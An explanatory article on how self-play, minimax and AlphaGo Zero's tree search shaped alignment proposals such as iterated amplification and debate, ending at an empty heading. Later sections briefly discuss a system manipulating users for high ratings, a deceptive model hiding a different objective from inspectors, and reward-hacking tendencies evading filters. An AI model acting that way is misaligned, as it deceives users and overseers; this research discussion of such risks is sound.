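# How techniques from game-playing AI were carried into alignment proposals

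## What did game-playing AI rely on?

Game-playing AI research builds programs that play games such as chess, Go and poker. Between 2016 and 2019, these programs overtook the best human players at Go, beat the strongest existing chess program and began to defeat professionals at the video game StarCraft. They did so mainly by playing against copies of themselves and by searching ahead through possible moves. In the same years, researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, began using these methods as models for supervising systems whose work people cannot check directly.

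People commonly train AI systems by comparing two answers and marking the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. This method needs a person who can tell which answer is better. On a task the supervisor could not do, such as auditing a very large program for security flaws, the supervisor may approve an answer that only looks right, and training will then produce more such answers. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2016 as the problem of using limited human supervision effectively in training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues restated it in 2022 for systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys the main proposals. Some set AI systems against each other, as in debate, where two systems argue before a judge. Others, such as iterated amplification,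 break a hard judgment into parts simple enough for people to supervise. Both ideas have precursors in game-playing programs, and both are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

The builders of Go programs had faced a similar difficulty. Past a certain strength, no human could tell the programs which moves were right, yet the programs kept improving. They relied on some game theory, a search method and several convenient features of board games that are easy to overlook.

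### Values and equilibria

Game-playing programs of this kind come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. They rely mainly on two functions, a policy and a value function. A policy is the learned rule a system uses to choose its next move or output. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. A value function gives the expected result from a situation if play continues under a given policy. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, a Go position with a value of 0.2 is one from which the policy wins 60% of the time (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2).

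Go is a zero-sum game: one player's gain is the other's loss. If the payoffs sum to another fixed number, as when two people divide a prize, the game is constant-sum and has the same equilibria as its zero-sum version. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example of a zero-sum game. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row; the other player gets the negative of that number.

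| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that scores the most against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper, which scores 1 a round. Suppose instead that a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, averaging 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 a round. Always playing rock would average 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always playing scissors 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, and the most the mixing player can be sure of averaging is −1/4 a round.

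If the player shifts to a third of each, every reply earns the opponent 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. No mix guarantees more, since any departure from equal thirds leaves the opponent some move with a positive return. The best result that a player can guarantee is the minimax value of the game, here 0. With p for the row player's mix, q for the column player's and A for the payoff table, it is

v = max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq).

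John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal, so the value is the same whichever player has to reveal a mix first.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent, even one who has studied that strategy. The opponent is already playing a best response at equilibrium, so switching can't raise the opponent's payoff. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, switching can't lower the first player's payoff either. This guarantee can fail in games that aren't zero-sum, where an opponent might switch to a strategy that lowers both players' payoffs.

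The guarantee sets only a modest minimum on average winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

### Self-play and its cycles

Nobody can write down the equilibrium of Go, so programs look for strong policies by self-play, which means training a policy on games against current or earlier copies of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the appeal of self-play with the Elo model, the rating system used in chess, in which the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference between two ratings. The curve is flat against a much weaker opponent, so the learner wins nearly every game whatever it changes, and the results carry almost no information about which changes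 helped. Self-play avoids this problem because a copy of the learner is always an opponent of about the right strength.

Self-play assumes that a player who beats its latest predecessor has also improved against all the earlier ones. This holds in what Balduzzi and colleagues call a transitive game, where every player v has a rating f(v) and the result between v and w is f(v) − f(w). It fails in rock-paper-scissors. The best response to a policy that always plays rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new policy beats the one before it by the largest possible margin, but after three rounds of training the learner is back to always playing rock. Smaller steps do not solve the problem. In the experiments of *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), a naive method that adjusted the probabilities gradually kept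 circling the equilibrium, where each move has a probability of one third, without converging to it. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between players with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Perfect information helps a good deal. In Go and chess both players see the whole position, so one could in principle find the value of every position by working backwards from finished games, taking the best move for whichever side is to play. Each position therefore has a best move, and neither player needs to randomise or bluff. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of this type, but in poker, or in games that are not zero-sum, it can oscillate and leave policies that are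 easy to exploit. Self-play with large neural networks is further still from what such proofs cover. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning competitive behaviour from scratch, notes that progress can stall even in transitive games, because training gets stuck in a local optimum or the network cannot represent the policy it needs. Plaat thinks a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning has yet to be developed.

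### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero to learn Go without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop built around one neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a list of move probabilities p, which serves as a prior, or first guess at what to play, and a number v between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player to move. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

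Before each move the program improves on the first guess by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a search that spends more simulations on moves that look promising and uses the results to choose a better move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At every position s along the way it takes the move a with the highest score under a rule named PUCT:

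score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the network's prior for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so Q determines the choice in a long search.

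Suppose a position has two legal moves and c is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.7, 13 visits and an average value of 0.25. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 3 visits and an average value of 0.20. The two moves have 16 visits in all, and the square root of 16 is 4.

- A: 0.25 + 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45
- B: 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50

A has the better average, but the next simulation goes to B because three visits are too few to estimate its value reliably. If that simulation returns 0.60, B's average rises to 0.30 and B gets the following simulation too, with a score of 0.55 against A's 0.46. If it returns −0.40, B's average drops to 0.05 and its score to 0.30, so the search goes back to A.

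When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves on the path. Earlier Go programs relied instead on rollouts, which are fast games played to the end, and the 2016 AlphaGo still used them alongside a network. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, so each simulation consists of one descent through the tree and one call to the network. The value changes sign at every turn on the way back up, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) states explicitly, because a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other.

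After the last simulation, the program counts the visits to each move. If A has 400 and B has 1,200, the search policy is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, compared with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. During the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in these proportions for variety, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also adds some noise to the priors at the top of the tree so that it occasionally tries moves with a low prior. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position with its search policy π and the outcome z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.

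Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result of the game, and the second pulls the prior towards the search policy. In the example, the second term is 0.99 with a prior of 0.7 and 0.3, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the prior matched the search policy exactly. The last term is a routine penalty that keeps the weights small. The search then uses the retrained network, which gives it better initial guesses and more accurate evaluations of positions, so the next batch of games is stronger. DeepMind used a new network to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best network.

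The earlier AlphaGo had also searched a tree. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explained at the time that AlphaGo Zero was new in keeping the outcome of each search and learning from it. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. A single pass through this trained network was therefore about as strong as the entire first AlphaGo system, which was rated 3,144 and beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors.

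Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This is probably the paper's most suggestive result for the problem of supervising systems stronger than their supervisors, because the program surpassed human strength without humans judging its moves at any stage.

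Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, showed that a program could learn by playing and, after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, play better than the person who wrote it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a backgammon network by self-play from random weights. After 200,000 games, with no expert knowledge, it equalled his previous program, which had learned from expert games. A later version with hand-made features and a shallow search finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, instead examined 200 million positions a second and scored them with an elaborate purpose-built formula. That approach never worked well for Go, where progress came with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in 2006 and then with neural networks. AlphaGo,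 which started from human games, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same training method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and lost none of their 100 games, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

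### Six assumptions

DeepMind's researchers described the AlphaGo Zero method as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, named protein folding, energy saving and the search for new materials as other possible uses, all problems with measurable results. The method depends on at least six assumptions, and Go satisfies some more fully than others.

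*Exact scoring* is the assumption that the rules determine the winner easily and without error. Tesauro had already listed clear-cut measures of performance among the reasons for studying board games. Plaat recounts that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol looked so odd that many spectators took it for a mistake. Training on those spectators' grades would have discouraged the move, but AlphaGo won the game, and only the result counts in training. Even in Go, human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind trained with a formal alternative, the Tromp-Taylor rules. To save computation, the program also resigned games that looked lost, with a threshold set to keep the share of resignations from winnable games below 5%, so a few of the recorded winners were wrong.

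*Opposed payoffs* means that whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Go satisfies this by definition. The loop relies on this property whenever the search flips the sign of a value, and the same property lets one network play both sides.

Because the players' payoffs are opposed, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, a property called *equilibrium safety*. The argument given for rock-paper-scissors also applies to Go, which has two players and, in DeepMind's version, a limit of 722 moves. One colour may have an advantage under perfect play, but an equilibrium player who alternates colours would score at least half on average against any opponent.

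The fourth assumption, *free simulation*, is that any number of games can be run without involving people or the real world. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used it to generate every position in its search and every game in its training. A person scoring one game a minute, without sleep, would need more than nine years to get through the 4.9 million games of the three-day run. Computing time was the only real constraint, but training required a lot of it. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors just to generate its training games.

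*Search improves play* is the assumption that more search makes a policy better by the measure that matters. AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 Elo points stronger with search than without it, which is strong evidence for the assumption in Go, and AlphaZero's strength at chess and shogi kept rising with thinking time. However, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves the policy only if the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. A search that looks for high values will also find positions that the network overrates. In Go the overrating tends not to last, because the games that follow end in losses and training moves the estimates towards those results. The assumption therefore depends on exact scoring and the ability to simulate games at will, and may not hold without them.

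The last condition is *learnable equilibrium*, meaning that practical training gets close enough to equilibrium for its guarantees to matter. Go meets this condition least securely. AlphaGo Zero's results were encouraging. It improved smoothly, without the oscillations its designers expected from earlier work, and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0. But nobody knows the equilibrium of Go, so nobody can measure how far a program is from it. Match results and Elo ratings describe play against the opponents that took part, whereas the equilibrium guarantee covers every possible opponent. For StarCraft, where players see only part of the map and strategies can beat one another in a cycle, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of varied opponents instead of relying on plain self-play.

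## How did AlphaGo Zero become a model for amplification?

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. The next day Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post in which he called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy". He was referring to his own strategy, which he had been writing about for a year. Researchers now call it iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

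Christiano was interested in where AlphaGo Zero's training signal came from. A reinforcement learner needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that accurately captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's network gets better at choosing moves by copying the results of a search, and that search consists largely of calls to the network itself. If a similar process could turn a system's first answers into better ones, the same kind of training might work on questions whose answers have no score.

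### Matching the two loops

Christiano's comparison has three parts.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | The prior over moves | A weak policy A, which answers a question directly |
| Amplification | 1,600 simulations of tree search, guided by the network | Many calls to A, for example to break a question into subquestions and answer each one |
| Distillation | Training the prior to match the search | Training A to give the amplified answer directly |

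In both loops the cheap policy chases a moving target, because the expensive process that calls it improves whenever it does. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, puts the recursion in one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where H is the human who coordinates the copies of A.

The table has no row for the result of the game. Christiano included it in the amplification step, which he described as tree search plus a rollout to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero's search uses no rollouts, and the result is used only afterwards, in training. The error doesn't affect the three rows above, but it obscures the fact that AlphaGo Zero learns from both the search and the result, while amplification has a counterpart only for the search.

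### One question, two rounds

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the idea on several puzzles, one of which is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose each of eight boxes contains a slip with the number of another box. Box 1 leads to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. If someone starts at box 1 and follows five slips, which box do they reach?

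H can open a box and read its slip, but has time for only a few steps per question, so H halves the problem. To follow four slips, H asks where two slips lead from the start, then where two more lead from there. If the number of slips is odd, H reads one more at the end. The model A receives the whole arrangement of boxes but at first answers at random.

In the first round, H can follow two or three slips from box 1 without help. For two slips, H opens box 1, which leads to box 4, and then box 4, which leads to box 7. H fails on the five-slip question because H has to ask A where two slips lead, and A replies with a random box. Distillation then trains A on H's answers to many two-slip and three-slip questions, with the slips arranged differently each time, until A can answer such questions in one step.

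In the second round, H tries the five-slip question again. A now answers that two slips from box 1 lead to box 7, and that two slips from box 7 lead to box 8. H opens box 8, reads the slip and correctly answers 5. After training on answers like this one, A can follow up to seven slips by itself. A third round would extend this to 15 slips, and a fifth to 63.

Errors compound from one level to the next. If A gets two-slip questions right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, H gets the five-slip question right about 96% of the time (0.98²). A ten-slip question takes two five-slip answers, so accuracy falls to 92%. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in their results. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level down, and the model always trailed the amplified system it was imitating. The early levels therefore have to become very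 reliable before the later ones can work.

### Did the idea come from AlphaGo Zero?

Amplification was not modelled on AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced a year after Christiano first posted *Capability amplification* on 2 October 2016. In his example, a person has twenty seconds to answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, with an assistant that cannot answer the question itself. The person asks how to measure solubility, then how much salt (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre of water, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The slides of Christiano's January 2017 talk *Scalable AI control* already describe a loop in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. AlphaGo Zero later provided an example of a similar loop working spectacularly.

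The game-playing half of the idea had a second, independent source. In May 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber described a method called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A tree search plans moves, a neural network learns to generalise from the plans, and the network then guides the next search. They applied the method to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and their program learned from scratch to beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion. The paper's title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. Plaat also compares learned networks to fast thinking and planning to slow thinking, but adds that nobody knows how similar the machine's processes are to human thought.

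Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to expert iteration. The key difference, they say, is that the search in expert iteration optimises an external objective, such as winning at Hex, while the objective in amplification is only implicit in how the person splits up a question and combines the answers. In their example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, waiting to see which works better would take about ten years per data point. A person could instead ask copies of the model about costs, likely usage and risks, and then weigh the answers. Weighing them involves value judgments, such as how much disruption is acceptable during construction. The hope is that the model learns those judgments as it learns to forecast, which makes amplification a proposal for value learning as well as a way to get better answers.

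### The fixed-point argument

A fixed point of the loop is a policy that amplification no longer changes, so that A = Amplify(H, A). In Go, it would be a network whose move probabilities already match those the search would produce. Christiano's central claim is that AlphaGo Zero converges towards such a fixed point, and that one could use the same behaviour for alignment without writing down the goal. He argues by induction that if the first policy is aligned, and if amplifying and distilling an aligned policy always gives another aligned policy, then every policy in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes.

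In *Capability amplification*, Christiano starts from an empty policy that does nothing. Amplifying it once gives a person working alone. Amplifying again gives a person who can consult people working alone, and so on. If everyone may ask two questions, ten rounds correspond to a tree of 1,023 people and twenty rounds to more than a million. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the limit, or fixed point, of this process as a massive tree of humans consulting each other, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A model would reach this limit only with unlimited data, size and training time. In Hubinger's analysis, whether the limit is aligned depends on the people in the tree and how they answer questions.

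Convergence alone guarantees very little, because if H always repeated whatever A said, every policy would be a fixed point, including the useless ones. The amplification step must also improve answers without changing their aims. Christiano did not think tree search would do this outside Go, and wrote that using it to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter named Ofer later gave the likely reason, which is that tree search maximises whatever measure it is given, and optimising an imperfect measure hard enough leads away from what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction. It may track the benefit to society fairly well until a system maximises it, when the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

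Christiano's alternative was to let the policy "think longer". He argued that if a policy starts out close enough to aligned, more thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned. This is plausible for a person of good will making a difficult decision. It is less clear for a large tree of people who each see a small piece of the problem. *Capability amplification* gives the example of writing a very good textbook on general relativity when each copy of H works for one day and has never learned calculus. Perhaps no copy could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, which would still have to write correct sentences together. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem. It is a problem for alignment as well as ability, since people can object only to plans they understand.

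The copies do not have to collaborate efficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, that is still a useful training target. They also note that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies would not have.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. It learned each task on small instances first and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever it predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

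| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle? | Halve the number of repetitions | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
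| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The shortest-path task comes closest to AlphaGo Zero's search. To improve on the model's guess at the first step of a path, H takes that guess and a second candidate, which may be another guess or a random neighbouring point. H checks that each is next to the starting point, asks the model which is closer to the destination, and keeps that one. Using the model to compare the candidates yields a better answer than its first guess.

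Even a program that stands in for a human has to be consulted sparingly if the experiment's results are to apply to real people. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This predictor, working with copies of the main model, generated nearly all of the training data. The step matters for the assumption of free simulation. Simulation in Go needs less and less computing. In his talk *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang credits the open-source program KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in the computing needed to train a strong player from nothing. Human time doesn't get cheaper like that, so amplification needs a model to predict the human's decisions, and any mistakes that model makes will enter the training data.

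For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. The direct method needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification worked without any and made only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, because learning to split a problem is much easier than learning to solve it.

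These results show that the loop can be stable without a score to learn from, which had been in some doubt. They are weaker evidence that amplification improves answers the way search improves play. H's method of splitting each problem was correct by design, and H got a true answer whenever it looked up a basic fact, such as the contents of one box. Under those conditions, more amplification had to produce better answers as long as the model learned from its training. The researchers say the experiments don't show whether humans can break down interesting real-world tasks. The setup was also simplified because the training questions already included every kind of subquestion H would ask, which a designer would have to arrange by hand in a realistic setting. When OpenAI announced the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual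 people.

### How far does the analogy hold?

Go players measure success only by the ability to win, so it isn't obvious what preserving alignment would mean for a Go program. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, suggested a way to separate alignment from capability. An aligned but weak program tries to win and usually loses. A capable but misaligned program is very good at steering games towards positions with some other property, and one could build it by giving a tree search a value network that scores positions by arbitrary criteria. AlphaGo Zero is mildly misaligned in this way whenever its search steers towards a position that it overrates, until training corrects the mistake. On this view, the search raises both capability and alignment, while retraining the network lowers both a little because the copy is imperfect. AlexMennen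 concludes that distillation in IDA doesn't have to be harmless, as long as the next round of amplification repairs the damage.

Charlie Steiner pointed out, in the comments on Christiano's 2019 reposting of the essay, that in Go that repair depends on games having a winner. Even when both players make bad or random moves, a simulated game has a winner, so it provides some information from outside the network. A chain of subquestions has no such result, so if the subanswers are wrong, the final answer will probably be wrong too, and the process may not reveal the error. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that amplification is grounded too, because the person eventually has to answer some questions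 with no A to consult. Steiner agreed that this was true of collecting training data, but not of the simulations in between.

Gurkenglas's reply should be more reassuring for some tasks than for others. In the box puzzle, the simplest step is reading a slip, and nobody gets that wrong. In the transit example, even the simplest questions would require forecasts and value judgments, and a consistent human error in those would spread to every answer built on them. Amplification seems to replace exact scoring with trust in people's judgment of small questions. This is less reliable, though probably better than asking the same people to judge the whole design at once.

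Ofer raised a separate worry about distillation, arguing that an arbitrary training step is not safe and that making it safe looked like the hardest part of the approach. Hubinger calls this the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained model is really pursuing the objective it was trained on. A model could reproduce the amplified answers in training while pursuing a different objective, and a deceptive model could do so deliberately. Go offers little guidance on this problem because there is no need to check whether AlphaGo Zero has a hidden objective other than winning.

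Hubinger examines one remedy, in which the amplified system inspects the model each time its training target changes, using tools that reveal the model's internal workings and inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The inspector would always be at least as strong as the systems the model had learned to imitate. But the model might still become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and a deceptive model might hide its deception even from an inspector stronger than itself. It might be easier to rule out deception indirectly, by verifying that the model chooses its outputs by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the amplified answer, without regard to their consequences.

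Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to Christiano's own work on such remedies. Ofer replied that restricting training to methods people can trust would leave the resulting systems far behind unrestricted ones. Assuming that distillation uses only supervised learning made safe in this way, Ofer gave a 10% chance that an aligned system would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents. In *Prize for probable problems*, he also offered money for objections to a vision that he said had "a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces".

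Distillation copies a model imperfectly, so its effect on alignment depends on what is lost. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a more optimistic possibility, in which distillation removes bad tendencies. If reinforcement learning has produced a capable system that sometimes exploits flaws in its reward, developers could filter those cases out of its outputs and train another model on the rest. The filter might not need to be as reliable as one used during reinforcement learning, which would push the system to learn to evade it. If few bad examples got through, the new model might not inherit the tendency.

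### Tree search in language models

Others took the analogy with AlphaGo Zero more literally and ran tree search on language models. A language model's probabilities for the next word can serve as the prior, but the search also needs a value estimate. A common way of training language models on human preferences produces a value network as a by-product, which developers usually throw away. In 2023 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues used such a network to guide Monte Carlo tree search while the model wrote. On four tasks, including making text less toxic, the results scored better than ordinary output from the same model. However, the scores came from learned judges of text, so this is also the arrangement that Christiano had warned about, a search for whatever an imperfect measure rates highly.

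AlphaGo Zero's method of using search to train a model over many rounds proved harder to apply to language models. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, searched over the steps with a value model, and trained both models on the answers they found. Text allows vastly more continuations than chess does, and when the researchers limited the number at each point, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model that could judge individual steps well. Search could still help a finished model answer questions, but the researchers could not get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model. R1 instead learned largely from complete answers to problems whose results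 a program could check, such as mathematics exercises.

Search improves play only under certain conditions, and one of them seems to be a trustworthy value estimate. Tree search has done much better where a program can check every step. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if each step is valid. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's training method and searches for proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also used tree search with Lean in a prover it released in August 2024, and the search raised the share of problems solved on a standard test from 60.2% to 63.5%. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement captures what somebody meant to ask. People translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean by hand before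 AlphaProof began its search.

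## How did self-play become debate?

Amplification borrows AlphaGo Zero's search but has no equivalent of a game's result. Debate, which OpenAI proposed in May 2018, does have one, because two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a person decides who won. Geoffrey Irving, the proposal's first author, explained its origins in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been thinking about answers that people cannot judge. A second system could explain each answer, but people might not understand the explanation either, so a third would have to explain the explanation, and so on with no obvious end. AlphaGo changed how he saw the problem. If the second system instead looks for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in those criticisms, the systems are playing a zero-sum game, and machine learning had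 just proved very good at such games.

### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the simplest version of the game as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

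The judge's instructions might be to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". What counts as useful depends on values, so if the question is what a company should do next, the debaters may have to argue about ethics as well as facts.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. The proposer, who answers first, says Alaska. The critic says Bali, which sounds warmer. The proposer objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the critic replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees no statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop earlier, since this judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

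Some of the rules would look odd in a human debate. A proposer who switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. A debater also loses if the opponent exposes one misleading argument, even if the others stand, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. Both sides choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

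Debate is a training method, so the finished system doesn't need to debate when someone uses it. It can just make its opening move, which is an answer. Irving suggested two slower options for important questions. The system could play a thousand debates in front of a model of the judge to see which answer tends to win, or the person asking could judge a few debates and learn the reasons for the answer.

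A model that predicts people's verdicts would judge most debates in training, much as a model of the human generated most of the training data for amplification. Irving and his co-authors expect the judging model to need less ability than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Irving was less sure of this in the interview. If a model had to reach human level to judge well, developers would need an aligned judge before they could train the debaters.

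The format can also handle answers too long for anyone to check. Each debater could write a 300-page book. If one book had a subtly malicious argument in the middle, the other debater would only have to point to that passage, so the best opening move would be to write the best book.

### A novice at the Go board

A novice cannot tell whether a Go move suggested by AlphaZero is good. But the novice could ask a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues view AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge, and they take its success as a reason to expect superhuman performance from debate.

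A single debate can settle a question because each player chooses the moves it expects to be strongest. Suppose a debate lasts six statements and each turn offers ten plausible things to say. There are a million possible debates, and the right answer may depend on all of them, but the judge reads only one. In that debate, the critic has chosen the objections it expects to do the most damage, so if the proposer still wins, the other objections were probably no better. The same reasoning applies to the proposer's choices. With perfect play on both sides, the result of the one debate equals the minimax value of the whole tree of possible debates.

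When debaters are imperfect, the result is only as reliable as their ability to find each other's mistakes. In Irving's example, a proposer claims that there are no black swans. One black swan would refute the claim, but if only one exists in the world, the critic may not find it, and the proposer wins with a false answer. AlphaZero has a similar limitation, since a game between two copies cannot expose a mistake that neither can exploit.

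The comparison is weaker at the end of the game, because the rules of Go determine the final score, whereas a debate ends with a claim that a person has to assess. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, that games have a score or a clear winner and most real tasks do not. A debate can produce a winner on any question, but it relies on the judge to choose one.

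### The central claim

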